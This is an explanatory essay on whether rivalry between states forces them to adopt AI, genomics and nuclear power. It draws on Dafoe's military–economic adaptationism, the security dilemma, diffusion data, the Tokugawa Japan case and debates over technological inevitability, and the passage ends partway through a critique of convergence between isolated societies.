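# Does competition force nations to adopt AI and other frontier technologies, and how much choice is left?

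## What does it mean to say that competition forces nations to adopt a technology?

Many governments, military planners and companies believe that rivalry between states leaves a country little choice about adopting powerful new technologies. In their view, a country that adopts one gains wealth or military strength, and a country that refuses falls behind until it has to adopt it too or yield to its rivals. Policymakers now apply this argument to artificial intelligence (AI), genomics (reading, interpreting and editing DNA) and nuclear power. AI and genomics are frontier technologies, meaning new, fast-developing technologies that promise large economic or military gains. Nuclear power was one in the 1950s, and its longer record helps test predictions about the other two.

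Allan Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on how far people control technological change and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, he responded to the argument that a technology only opens a door and people can choose whether to walk through it. He said that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his account, many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually come under pressure too. They then either adopt the technology or lose their resources to the group that has it.

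### Four questions in one

A government that accepts this argument still has to decide whether to adopt the technology, when, in what form, and under what rules and ownership. Adoption here means putting a technology to real use in a country's economy, government or armed forces. Rivalry may settle the first question and leave the other three open. If every rival has electricity, a country without it will be poorer and weaker, but its parliament still has to decide whether to build large plants or small ones, and whether towns, companies or the state should own them.

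Britain chose how to adopt electricity, but that choice lasted only as long as the country could bear the extra cost. Dafoe draws on Thomas Hughes, a historian of energy systems, who described how Britain relied on local power plants under local control. Hughes thought this suited British ideas of democracy better than one large national system. Over time the local systems became too expensive, and the country moved towards a national grid, a change that Dafoe connects with the pressure of war.

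The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress charged in 2022 with advising on American leadership in the field, separates the questions in a similar way. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) warns that the United States must act within three years or risk a setback from which it may never recover. But the commissioners call trying to "out-China China" a losing strategy. They prefer a partnership in which industry leads and government supports, and they ask the Department of Defense to define principles for ethical use. In their view, rivalry settles whether a nation adopts biotechnology and puts strong pressure on when, but the nation can still choose the form, rules and ownership, and those choices may even be a source of strength.

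According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), actors with fewer bureaucratic and ethical constraints may exploit a technology faster and more effectively than those under strict regulation. Where that holds, one country's lax rules put pressure on other countries to loosen theirs, and the fourth question is less open than the commissioners assume.

### Three meanings of "force"

The word "force" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nations cannot refuse a technology, that refusing would ruin them, or that refusing puts them at a disadvantage and becomes rarer over time. These claims differ greatly in strength, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

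Japan refused guns for roughly 200 years, which disproves the claim that refusal is impossible. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the government brought the country's gunmakers together in one place and paid them not to make guns. According to Dafoe, the country lost the technology. The policy held until 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. The refusal then proved ruinous for the shogunate. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new regime set out to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan, and that a state on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom to refuse.

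Most public statements of the argument are about ruin. The commissioners on biotechnology say Americans can act swiftly or "do nothing and accept defeat". The White House used similar language in its July 2025 AI plan, quoted in Asia Times: "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Both statements are about coming first rather than adopting the technologies, which the United States already uses on a large scale. A country could make good use of either technology while another led in inventing it, so evidence that refusing it would be ruinous is not evidence that coming second would be.

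Contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reject the idea of an AI race because competition in AI has no finish line. They also argue that rivals copy and reverse-engineer AI knowledge quickly, so a country that races ahead often speeds up its competitors. If knowledge leaks, a country that waits can catch up more easily, which makes delay less dangerous and weakens the pressure to adopt early. But leaks also put the technology within reach of more states, which strengthens the pressure to adopt eventually because it is harder for any state to count on its rivals doing without it.

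The weakest claim is that refusing a technology puts states at a disadvantage and becomes rarer over time. This claim describes states as a group, so it allows some to hold out, even for a long time, as long as their number shrinks. To test it, researchers need records of many countries over many decades. A plausible motive for adopting new technology is fear of being vulnerable to attack or coercion, as Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System*.

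### Invention, adoption and diffusion

Such records exist, but they measure several things that are easy to confuse. Invention is the creation of a technology, and adoption is its use in a particular country. Diffusion is its spread between countries or through one country's economy. In the simplest model of diffusion, which economists first fitted to the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers, the share of potential users who have adopted by time t follows an S-shaped curve:

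Y(t) = a / (1 + e^−(b + ct))

Here a is the share that adopts in the long run, c sets the speed of adoption, and b shifts the curve earlier or later. Half of the eventual adopters have the technology at t = −b/c. For states, claiming that refusal becomes rarer amounts to saying that a is close to 1. It doesn't imply anything about how fast adoption happens or whether a given country adopts early or late.

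In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimated a richer model for 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They found that the adoption lag, the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, fell from about 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to about 15 years for post-2000 ones. According to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022.

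Adoption also depends on how much a country uses a technology after it arrives. Fink and his colleagues measured this too, for example in telephones or kilowatt-hours per person, and found that developing economies reach on average 53 percent of the level of advanced ones. Earlier, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) had found that over 200 years poor countries caught up in how early they got new technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. For technologies from after 2000, Fink and his colleagues see the first signs that the gap in use is closing as well. A country can therefore count as having adopted a technology but gain little economic or military power from it, for example if only a few thousand of its people have a chatbot subscription.

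A short adoption lag also does not show that rivalry caused the adoption. People buy telephones because they are useful, and would do so even without hostile neighbours. Some technologies spread slowly despite intense rivalry because they require great scale, large amounts of capital or scarce materials. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review gives nuclear weapons as the leading example, since the main obstacle for states that wanted them has been access to fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), not a lack of knowledge.

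### Technological determinism and its critics

The argument about states is part of an older debate over who or what controls technological change. Technological determinism covers views that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Several of its best-known theorists wrote between the 1960s and the 1980s. Langdon Winner wrote of autonomous technology and Lewis Mumford of "the Machine". Jacques Ellul held that people do make choices, but under pressure from what he called *la technique*, meaning whatever works most efficiently.

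A later generation of sociologists and historians responded with social constructivism, the view that groups and institutions shape technology. They studied inventions closely and found competing designs, dead ends and arguments among people who did not know how things would turn out. In their accounts, the form of the bicycle or the aeroplane was not predetermined. When Dafoe began a doctorate at Cornell, then a centre of this work, scholars there told him that determinism was a straw man that nobody serious defended.

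Dafoe thinks that the label covers several distinct claims, some of them hard to deny:

- **Technological politics.** People build their political aims into things. The straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot.
- **Technological momentum.** Systems become hard to change once people have invested in them. American cities that spread out around the car cannot easily acquire a dense centre for pedestrians.
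- **Unintended consequences.** New technologies have effects that nobody chose or foresaw, and societies spend years adapting to them.
- **Long-run trends.** Over centuries, energy use, transport speeds and the complexity of societies have risen in ways that no one's intentions seem to explain.

Only the last of these comes close to the claim that nations have no choice. Technological politics presupposes choice, since somebody has to pick the design. Momentum mainly concerns timing, because a government has more freedom before it commits to a system than after. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, Van de Poel (2020) describes a co-evolutionary view between the two camps, on which technology and society shape each other and neither determines the other. He finds all three outlooks in current debates about AI.

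Dafoe reconciles the camps by observing that they work at different scales. Scholars who study individual decisions tend to reach constructivist conclusions, and scholars who compare many societies over long periods tend to reach determinist ones. Dafoe believes they can both be right about what they observe, and illustrates this with the tides. In his analogy, one group of scientists explains waves by the wind and another explains them by thrown rocks. A third researcher reports that all over the world the water is highest when the moon is overhead, but cannot say how the moon moves water. The first two groups would be wrong to dismiss the pattern for lack of a mechanism, although they could fairly ask for one. Dafoe proposes that competition between societies is the mechanism behind the long-run trends of history, a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism.

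Scholars' methods can shape their conclusions, so the division among them does not by itself prove that determinism holds at the large scale. A historian who reads the minutes of meetings will see people making decisions that an economist who averages over a hundred countries will miss. Dafoe grants part of this, and adds that competition is hard to see up close because wars are rare and leaders act on the prospect of war. In an archive, a response to foreign pressure can look just like an ideology of national greatness.

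A cabinet deciding about AI or reactors acts for one country over a few years or decades, which puts its decision between the two scales. Evidence about many societies over centuries supports the claim that refusal becomes rarer, but it does not show that refusal or delay would ruin this country now. Tokugawa Japan, for example, was an exception to the pattern for longer than most modern states have existed.

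Critics also worry that belief in inevitability changes politics whether or not the belief is true. Dotson (2015), who studies how people come to see certain technologies as unavoidable, treats it as well established among scholars of technology that determinism has an antidemocratic slant. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the story of a race with China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, in support of goals that include lighter regulation and military partnerships. Dafoe answers that reformers who are naive about what is possible will waste their effort where the system resists. Both points can be true. If a company profits from the race argument, that is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not make the argument false.

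### What AI, genomics and nuclear power offer a state

AI is useful in almost every industry as well as in war. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and security benefits, which implies that much of the benefit goes to the leader. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, instead presents AI as a broad driver of growth, from which a country can benefit by securing a place in international production networks. On this view, most of the benefit goes to countries that use AI well.

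Genomics can improve medicine and farming through treatments aimed at a particular cancer, prevention of inherited illness, and hardier crops and livestock. It can also give a state power over people and other states. NSCEB reports that the Chinese government uses genomic surveillance to identify and track Uyghur Muslims, and that 79 percent of the American biopharmaceutical companies in a 2024 industry survey depended on Chinese firms for some part of their manufacturing. A state that controls the supply of a vital drug could withhold it in a crisis. NSCEB's warnings about genetically enhanced soldiers are much more speculative.

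Nuclear power offers large amounts of steady electricity and less dependence on imported fossil fuels, though a country may come to depend on foreign reactor designs or nuclear fuel instead. President Trump's executive order in the Federal Register, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025), objects that 87 percent of the reactors installed worldwide since 2017 use designs from two foreign countries, and that the United States relies heavily on foreign uranium and enrichment. Unlike most other energy sources, nuclear power is also linked to weapons. Enrichment plants that make reactor fuel can, with further processing, make material for a bomb, so a state that builds them for its power stations also gains a military option.

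## How does rivalry push states to adopt?

The image of technology as an open door goes back to the medievalist Lynn White. FPRI's *War and Technology* (2009), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, applies it to armed forces: technology shapes warfare more than any other outside force, but military technology is still not deterministic. Dafoe's reply, that competition forces societies through the door, rests on his theory of military–economic adaptationism, in which competition narrows the paths societies can take. It works in four steps:

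1. A new technology appears. Each society can use it, ignore it or ban it.
2. One society finds a use for it that brings wealth or military strength.
3. That society's gains put pressure on the others, through war, through trade or through fear of falling behind.
4. The others adopt the technology, or they lose resources to those that have it.

This is a process of selection, in which states with more competitive technology gain power and resources at the expense of the rest, even if nobody intends it. The process can break down at any step. For example, an ocean may shield a state from this pressure for generations, or a state may want the technology but lack the engineers to use it.

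Competition is one of several filters in Dafoe's scheme. He told 80,000 Hours that two people can build roughly what they like on a small scale, because the choice depends only on them. If they want their way of doing things to spread, they need money and must avoid too much opposition, so economic competition begins to matter. Military competition constrains them further, and in his thesis Dafoe put the natural environment above both, since a society can outcompete its neighbours and still ruin the land it lives on. The scheme implies that competition most constrains practices that are expensive or that decide wars, so a government has much more freedom over how its people dress than over how the country makes steel.

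Dafoe leaves some freedom even over expensive choices. He describes history as a system that resists people's efforts to change it, sometimes fully and sometimes only in part. His example of strong resistance is the recovery of Germany and Japan, whose economies returned to their prewar paths within a decade of the Second World War. Where the resistance is weaker, people can change the outcome. He thinks individuals matter a great deal in crises. He also allows that researchers worried about AI safety may have brought the training methods behind today's chatbots forward by a few years, although companies would have needed those methods eventually. In his account, people can often hasten or delay a useful technology but can seldom prevent it.

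### Conquest, economic decline and imitation

A state that refuses a technology can lose resources, most directly when a better-equipped army conquers its land. New technology can also weaken natural defences. According to *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mongol light cavalry made remoteness a weaker defence, and modern navies did the same to oceans.

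A state can also lose economic weight while keeping all its land. If its rivals grow faster, its share of world output shrinks, and in time it has less money for weapons and less influence over the rules of trade. Daniels and Chang's history suggests that the Industrial Revolution made this kind of loss matter more. Before it, farm and workshop productivity rose slowly, so seizing territory was a primary way for a group to become richer and safer. Afterwards, a state could also grow richer and more powerful by applying new technology at home, which gave it a stronger reason to keep up with its neighbours' factories.

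Emulation, which means copying a rival's technology or methods because they appear to work, can begin before a state has lost anything. Kenneth Waltz gave the standard account in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states have no government above them to protect them, so each has to look after itself, and those that do so badly suffer. Governments see who is doing well and copy them, especially in military matters, so competing states become more alike. In one of his examples, other powers imitated Prussia's general staff, the corps of trained officers who planned its wars, after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870.

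Dafoe makes a similar point with the idea of vicarious selection, which he credits to a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel, where failure does little harm, instead of building one aeroplane after another and watching each crash. Governments can likewise study other countries' defeats, which lets competition shape their decisions during long periods of peace.

Imitation is harder to interpret than conquest. Dafoe concedes that communities copy those they admire, and that wealth and power attract admiration, so a government that copies out of fear can look much like one that copies out of respect. States also don't always copy what defeats them. Daniels and Chang point out that many European states failed to adopt mass armies even after Napoleon won a series of dramatic victories with them, because such armies threatened the hierarchy within their own militaries.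 Waltz described a tendency, so his claim allows for rulers who would rather risk losing a war than arm their peasants.

### The security dilemma

Fear can push states to adopt a technology even when none of them wants to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, examined situations in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. He cited a British army memorandum of 1903 about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, compared three cases:

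- If Britain alone built a railway, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost.
- If Russia alone built one, it would gain a considerable offensive advantage.
- If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing.

Nicholson concluded that building was better on balance, since the worst outcome was to be the only power without a railway. Jervis noticed that Nicholson never considered a fourth case, in which neither side built. Britain would then have been as secure as if both had built, and richer. Britain may still have been right to doubt that Russia would refrain from building. But Nicholson made the pressure to build look stronger than it was by leaving out the option both governments might have preferred.

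Jervis argues that the strength of the dilemma depends above all on how badly a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. States can usually survive more than people can. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because the sea and a stable political system allowed it to wait until an enemy had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers around it and could not wait as long. By the same reasoning, two governments facing the same invention and the same rival can have very different amounts of time to decide whether to adopt it.

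Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme believed the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would make catastrophe almost certain. Jervis adds that states find it harder to cooperate when a military-industrial complex values arms for their own sake. A government may therefore feel forced to adopt a technology when it could safely have waited.

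The dilemma gets worse when outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Many military drones, for example, look just like civilian ones, while a battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship. In the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) calls the ease of telling the two uses apart "dual-use distinguishability". When it is low, a state cannot be sure that its rival's intentions are peaceful, so it prepares for the worst.

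Kot argues that this confusion depends on the country that has the technology as well as on the technology itself, which was the focus of most earlier work. Outsiders find it harder to rule out a military purpose when private firms must serve the state's goals, or when civilian and military industries are closely connected. Kot uses this to explain American export controls on China. From the 1990s, the United States approved sales of dual-use goods for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As Chinese policy brought companies, the state and the armed forces closer together, American officials found it harder to tell these sales apart. In October 2022 they restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China as a whole. They said their target was the military, while some analysts saw an attempt to stop China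 from becoming an economic equal.

Kot acknowledges that a single case cannot establish the theory. Growing hostility could have made American officials more suspicious of civilian firms whatever China's economy looked like. If the theory is right, though, military rivalry could also push states to adopt AI for civilian use. A country that uses AI only in its hospitals and banks may still alarm rivals that cannot tell a commercial data centre from a military one, and those rivals may feel they have to match it.

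### How quickly would slower growth punish a refusal?

A simple model shows how long economic decline would take to make refusal costly. Let A be the combined economic weight of the states that adopt a technology, measured for example by their output, and let N be the weight of those that do not. Suppose that non-adopters grow at a rate g and adopters at g + s, where s is the extra growth that the technology brings each year. The common rate g cancels out, and the ratio between the two groups grows exponentially:

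A(t) / N(t) = (A(0) / N(0)) × e^(st)

If adopters start with 1 percent of total weight, the ratio of their weight to that of non-adopters begins at 1/99. They reach 50 percent when the ratio equals 1, at t = ln(99)/s, or about 4.6/s. The same formula gives the position of a country that refuses to adopt while a rival of equal size adopts.

| Extra growth a year (s) | Years for adopters to go from 1% to 50% of total weight | Years until a country that refuses is half the size of its rival | Its size relative to the rival after 10 years |
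|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 919 | 139 | 95% |
| 2% | 230 | 35 | 82% |
| 5% | 92 | 14 | 61% |

In the model, a technology can take centuries to transform the world and still put a government under pressure within a generation. If adoption adds 2 percent to growth each year, adopters need 230 years to reach half of the total, but a country that refuses will be half the size of its rival after 35 years. If it adds 0.5 percent, the country will be only 5 percent smaller after a decade, a loss that many governments could accept while they wait for better designs or write better rules.

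The model also gives reason to doubt that slower growth alone explains how technologies spread. Adopters would need an advantage of about 31 percent a year to go from 1 to 50 percent of world weight in 15 years, the adoption lag that Fink and his colleagues estimated for recent technologies. They would need about 9 percent a year to do so in 50 years, the lag for older technologies. The comparison is rough, because arriving in a country is different from making up half of world weight, but the required advantages are very large. Most states must therefore be adopting technologies because they copy others or because their people find them useful, long before economic decline leaves them no alternative.

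The most doubtful assumption is that the extra growth continues indefinitely. Many technologies raise output once and then stop adding to its growth. If adopters became 10 percent richer and afterwards grew at the same rate as everyone else, their share would rise from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent and stay there. Even a long-lasting advantage is unlikely to be constant. Firms often spend years reorganising before a new technology makes them more productive, and accidents or bad investments can leave early adopters worse off than those who waited.

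The model also keeps every state in its original group, so it leaves out imitation. It ignores trade, which lets a country benefit from medicines or machines it did not make. It also leaves out war, although one war can change the balance between states faster than decades of growth. And economic weight is only a rough measure of power. Daniels and Chang note that Japan in 1938 had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its output, but had built a navy that could challenge the American one.

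### Japan before and after 1853

Dafoe chose Japan as his case of a society that had acted against competitive pressure. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, when rival warlords were fighting for control of the country. Japanese smiths learned to copy the guns, and within a few decades armies were using them in large numbers. The wars ended when Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his rivals at Sekigahara in 1600. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Transformation of Japan after the Meiji Restoration* (2017), he became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603, and his family held the title until 1868.

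The best-known version of Dafoe's story that the Tokugawa deliberately gave up guns is Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, offered Japan as proof that a nation could give up a weapon, an encouraging idea for readers who hoped for nuclear disarmament.

Historians of Japan have challenged this story. The Tokugawa government restricted gun production, but it and the regional lords kept stocks of guns, and schools of gunnery kept teaching. David Howell, in a 2009 article on the social life of firearms in Tokugawa Japan, described how widely villagers used guns to drive wild animals from their crops. Soldiers had little use for better weapons, because Japan fought no major war for two centuries after the government put down the Shimabara rebellion in 1638. Japanese gunners kept their matchlocks, fired with a burning cord, while European armies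 moved to flintlocks and later rifles.

If the critics are right, Japan neglected guns more than it refused them, so the case is poor evidence that a society can choose to give up a powerful weapon. It is still good evidence for Dafoe's mechanism, perhaps better than deliberate refusal would be. Guns spread quickly while the warlords were fighting each other, and their development slowed once the Tokugawa had no serious rivals at home and no nearby enemy able to invade by sea.

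The government also partly controlled how isolated Japan was. It limited European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki, who brought books and news as well as goods. Through them and through Chinese merchants, officials learned that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842. The lord of Saga, who shared responsibility for guarding Nagasaki, had a furnace built for casting iron cannon around 1850, about three years before the American fleet appeared. So some Japanese leaders were already copying Western technology because they expected a threat.

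Perry arrived in Japan in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe describes how Perry demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back within a year. When the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more. He did, and in 1854 the shogunate agreed to open two ports. Further treaties in 1858 limited the tariffs Japan could charge and put foreigners under the jurisdiction of their own consuls.

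No foreign power conquered Japan, but the threat of conquest was convincing. The treaties took away part of the country's control over its trade and weakened the shogunate at home. The emperor lived in Kyoto, the official capital, but the shogun's government in Edo, now Tokyo, held real power, according to a study for the Developmental Leadership Program. Western warships fired on two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, in 1863 and 1864. Rivalry inside Japan again sped up the adoption of Western arms, as both domains then bought modern weapons and used them to help overthrow the shogunate and establish a new government in the emperor's name in 1868.

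The Meiji government abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the samurai's claim to be the country's only warriors. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. A government that kept relying on matchlocks and sword-bearing samurai would have had little chance of keeping the country independent. To that extent, rivalry forced Japan to adopt modern weapons and industry.

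It settled much less about the form of the new state. Japan's leaders modelled their navy on Britain's and their army first on France's and later on Germany's. The constitution of 1889 owed a great deal to Prussia. The leaders also encouraged Western clothes and hairstyles, which had little to do with winning wars. The historian Umegaki, whose work is discussed on the blog Frog in a Well, describes the early Meiji state as a series of shifting coalitions, in which some policies surprised half of the leadership. Later writers saw a coherent programme because they knew how well it had turned out. At the time, leaders who agreed that Japan had to become stronger often disagreed about how.

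China faced similar pressure with a worse result. *A Proto-Developmental State?*, a paper on the late Qing dynasty, notes that writers often hold up China as the opposite of Japan after 1868. It also reports that scholars long dismissed the Self-Strengthening Movement, a Chinese programme of military modernisation and industrialisation from 1861 to 1893, as a folly, and that historians have since begun to revise that judgement. China tried to adopt Western arms and industry but still lost the war of 1895 to Japan. Rivalry can give a government a strong reason to adopt a technology without giving it the means to use that technology well.

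### If states rarely die, what is left of the pressure?

Since 1945, few states have faced the danger that Japan feared. In *State Death*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal notes that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. She attributes the rarity of violent takeovers since the Second World War to a norm against conquest that the United States has promoted and enforced. Many states with weak armies and old technology have survived for decades. If refusing a technology no longer destroys a state, competition between states has lost its harshest penalty. Waltz himself remarked that states die far less often than firms do.

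The theory has a further problem, even in the period when states often died. Fazal finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to disappear. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania lost their independence to the Soviet Union in 1940 because they were small and lay between it and Germany, and no technology they chose could have made them a match for either. If location decides which states die, the survivors will not always be those that adopted the best technology.

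Researchers still disagree about how much the norm of sovereignty explains. According to a summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), a book by Lemke compares recognised states with other groups that have controlled territory since 1810, including rebels and unrecognised governments such as Somaliland's. Lemke finds that defeat in war makes both more likely to cease to exist. After 1945, however, the norm appears to have lowered that risk more for the unrecognised groups than for the recognised states. If the norm worked mainly by protecting recognised states from conquest, we would expect them to have benefited more, so the finding suggests that other changes also helped.

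The objection does not remove the economic pressure, because a state with secure borders can still become poor compared with its neighbours and lose influence over them. But this is a milder penalty than disappearing, and it gives the state more time. A government may reasonably accept slightly slower growth in return for something its citizens value, though it could hardly accept foreign occupation for the same reason.

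States can also keep imitating each other without conquest, because governments prepare for wars that may never come. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, but he thinks warnings about losing ground to an adversary still have great force in domestic politics. Peace may also be partly a result of preparation. If potential victims deter attacks by keeping their forces modern, conquests will be rare even though states are under considerable pressure to modernize.

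This reply makes the theory impossible to refute if war counts as proof of pressure and peace as proof that the pressure worked. The theory has to make predictions that could be wrong, for instance that states with strong allies or wide seas around them will adopt military technologies later than exposed states of similar wealth.

The norm against conquest may not last. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), an essay carried by RealClearWorld, Fazal calls it a crumbling pillar of the international order. She regards Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an outlier because Russia tried to take an entire country. But she expects other powers to be more tempted by wars of conquest if Russia keeps part of Ukraine, especially if other governments recognise the transfer. States next to a stronger power with a claim on their land would then have the least time to experiment with new military technology. Portugal,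 whose border with Spain has been largely settled for centuries, could take longer than Taiwan.

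## Is the course of technology already fixed?

Dafoe thinks people can often hasten or delay a useful technology but can seldom prevent it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that sells tools for automating work, make a stronger claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physics and economic incentives have more or less settled what people will invent, in what order and in what form. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way.

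Their argument has four premises:

1. Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses.
2. Simultaneous discovery is common. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium, and neither knew of the other.
3. Isolated societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had lived apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies.
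4. Efforts to block a technology fail if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

Applying this to AI, they expect a nation that refuses it to fall far behind quickly, since a machine can in principle do any task. They expect machines that replace workers to win out over tools that assist them, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. In their view, people can only choose whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

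They concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but they think giving it up entirely is impossible. This concession weakens their opening claim, because a government that can delay one technology but not another can change the order in which the two arrive. Regulation can also change a technology's form. However, neither point weakens their claim about direction, meaning which technologies humanity ends up with.

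### Dependence leaves much of the order open

The writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois has mapped over 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and more than 1,700 links between them. In Asterisk, he traces one line from silk weaving to computers through the punch cards that controlled looms. His map supports the premise that inventions depend on earlier ones.

Some inventions require earlier ones, which rules out some orders of invention but permits many others. If each of ten inventions requires the one before it, they can arrive in only one order. If they form two separate chains of five, there are 252 possible orders, and if none requires any other, there are more than 3.6 million. Lens grinding had to come before the telescope, but the telescope could have come before or after the printing press.

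Barnett and colleagues also believe that invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Other inventions took far longer. The hourglass requires blown glass, which glassmakers in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago, but Fortier-Dubois found no evidence of an hourglass before an Italian painting of 1338. The ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to a passage by the writer Brian Potter on the blog (Roughly) Daily.

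### How common is simultaneous discovery?

The best-known example of simultaneous invention is the telephone. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical designs on the same day in 1876. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of which had two or more independent inventors at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 cases by 1961. He also pointed out that scholars had repeatedly discovered the pattern themselves, as Potter notes in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*.

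The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that covered whole fields, because a list of famous simultaneous discoveries cannot show how often they happen. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2 percent said that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5 percent. A study of protein structures, a field with unusually complete records, found that 2.9 percent had more than one independent discoverer. Clancy estimates very roughly that inventors recreate at most 8 percent of inventions patented in the United States in the following decade.

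These rates also suggest how long a discovery would be delayed if the first discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else makes the discovery is p each year, the chance that nobody has made it after n years is (1 − p)^n.

| Type of idea | Chance of rediscovery each year | Still missing after 20 years | Still missing after 50 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patented invention | 0.8% | 85% | 67% | 86 years |
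| Academic paper | 2.5% | 60% | 28% | 27 years |
| Important idea | 10% | 12% | 0.5% | 7 years |

The 10 percent rate for important ideas is Clancy's illustration rather than a measurement, but he has evidence that important ideas are more often discovered independently. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved independently averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge doesn't depend on particular researchers, but that minor ideas do. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people look for them.

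A much larger study, Li, Lin and Wu's *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), drew the more sweeping conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable, while funding and institutions shape how and when they come. It selected 12,564 influential papers that later scientists cited instead of the earlier work those papers built on, and treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, and simultaneous discoveries are not always independent. The study's examples include the double helix of DNA, which it credits to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as well as to James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. Of 64 papers classed as simultaneous discoveries in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), 30 were cases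 of the same scientists publishing their findings in several places.

Wars come closer to a rerun of history. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when scientists on opposing sides largely lost touch and their topics drifted further apart every year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole fields that Americans barely studied. After the Cold War ended, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. So rivalry between states can make their research less alike when it cuts off communication.

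When a goal is widely known, competitors can reach it at nearly the same time. In November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same conjecture within hours of each other. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed it in 1979. The conjecture is that one calculation on a square table of numbers, the permanent, requires vastly more steps than a similar one, the determinant, as the table grows. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar but noted that the results differed in strength. For a table with n rows, Anthropic proved that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, while OpenAI proved the weaker bound exp(c(log n)^(5/4)).

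The two proofs fit Clancy's picture of a robust trunk and variable twigs. They also show how quickly a discovery can follow once new tools make it possible, even after decades without one. But both companies were competing to solve famous problems, so we can infer little from this case about technologies that nobody is looking for.

### Wheels without carts

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago denies that isolated societies converge so neatly. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God chooses whom to save before they are born. Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, although the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

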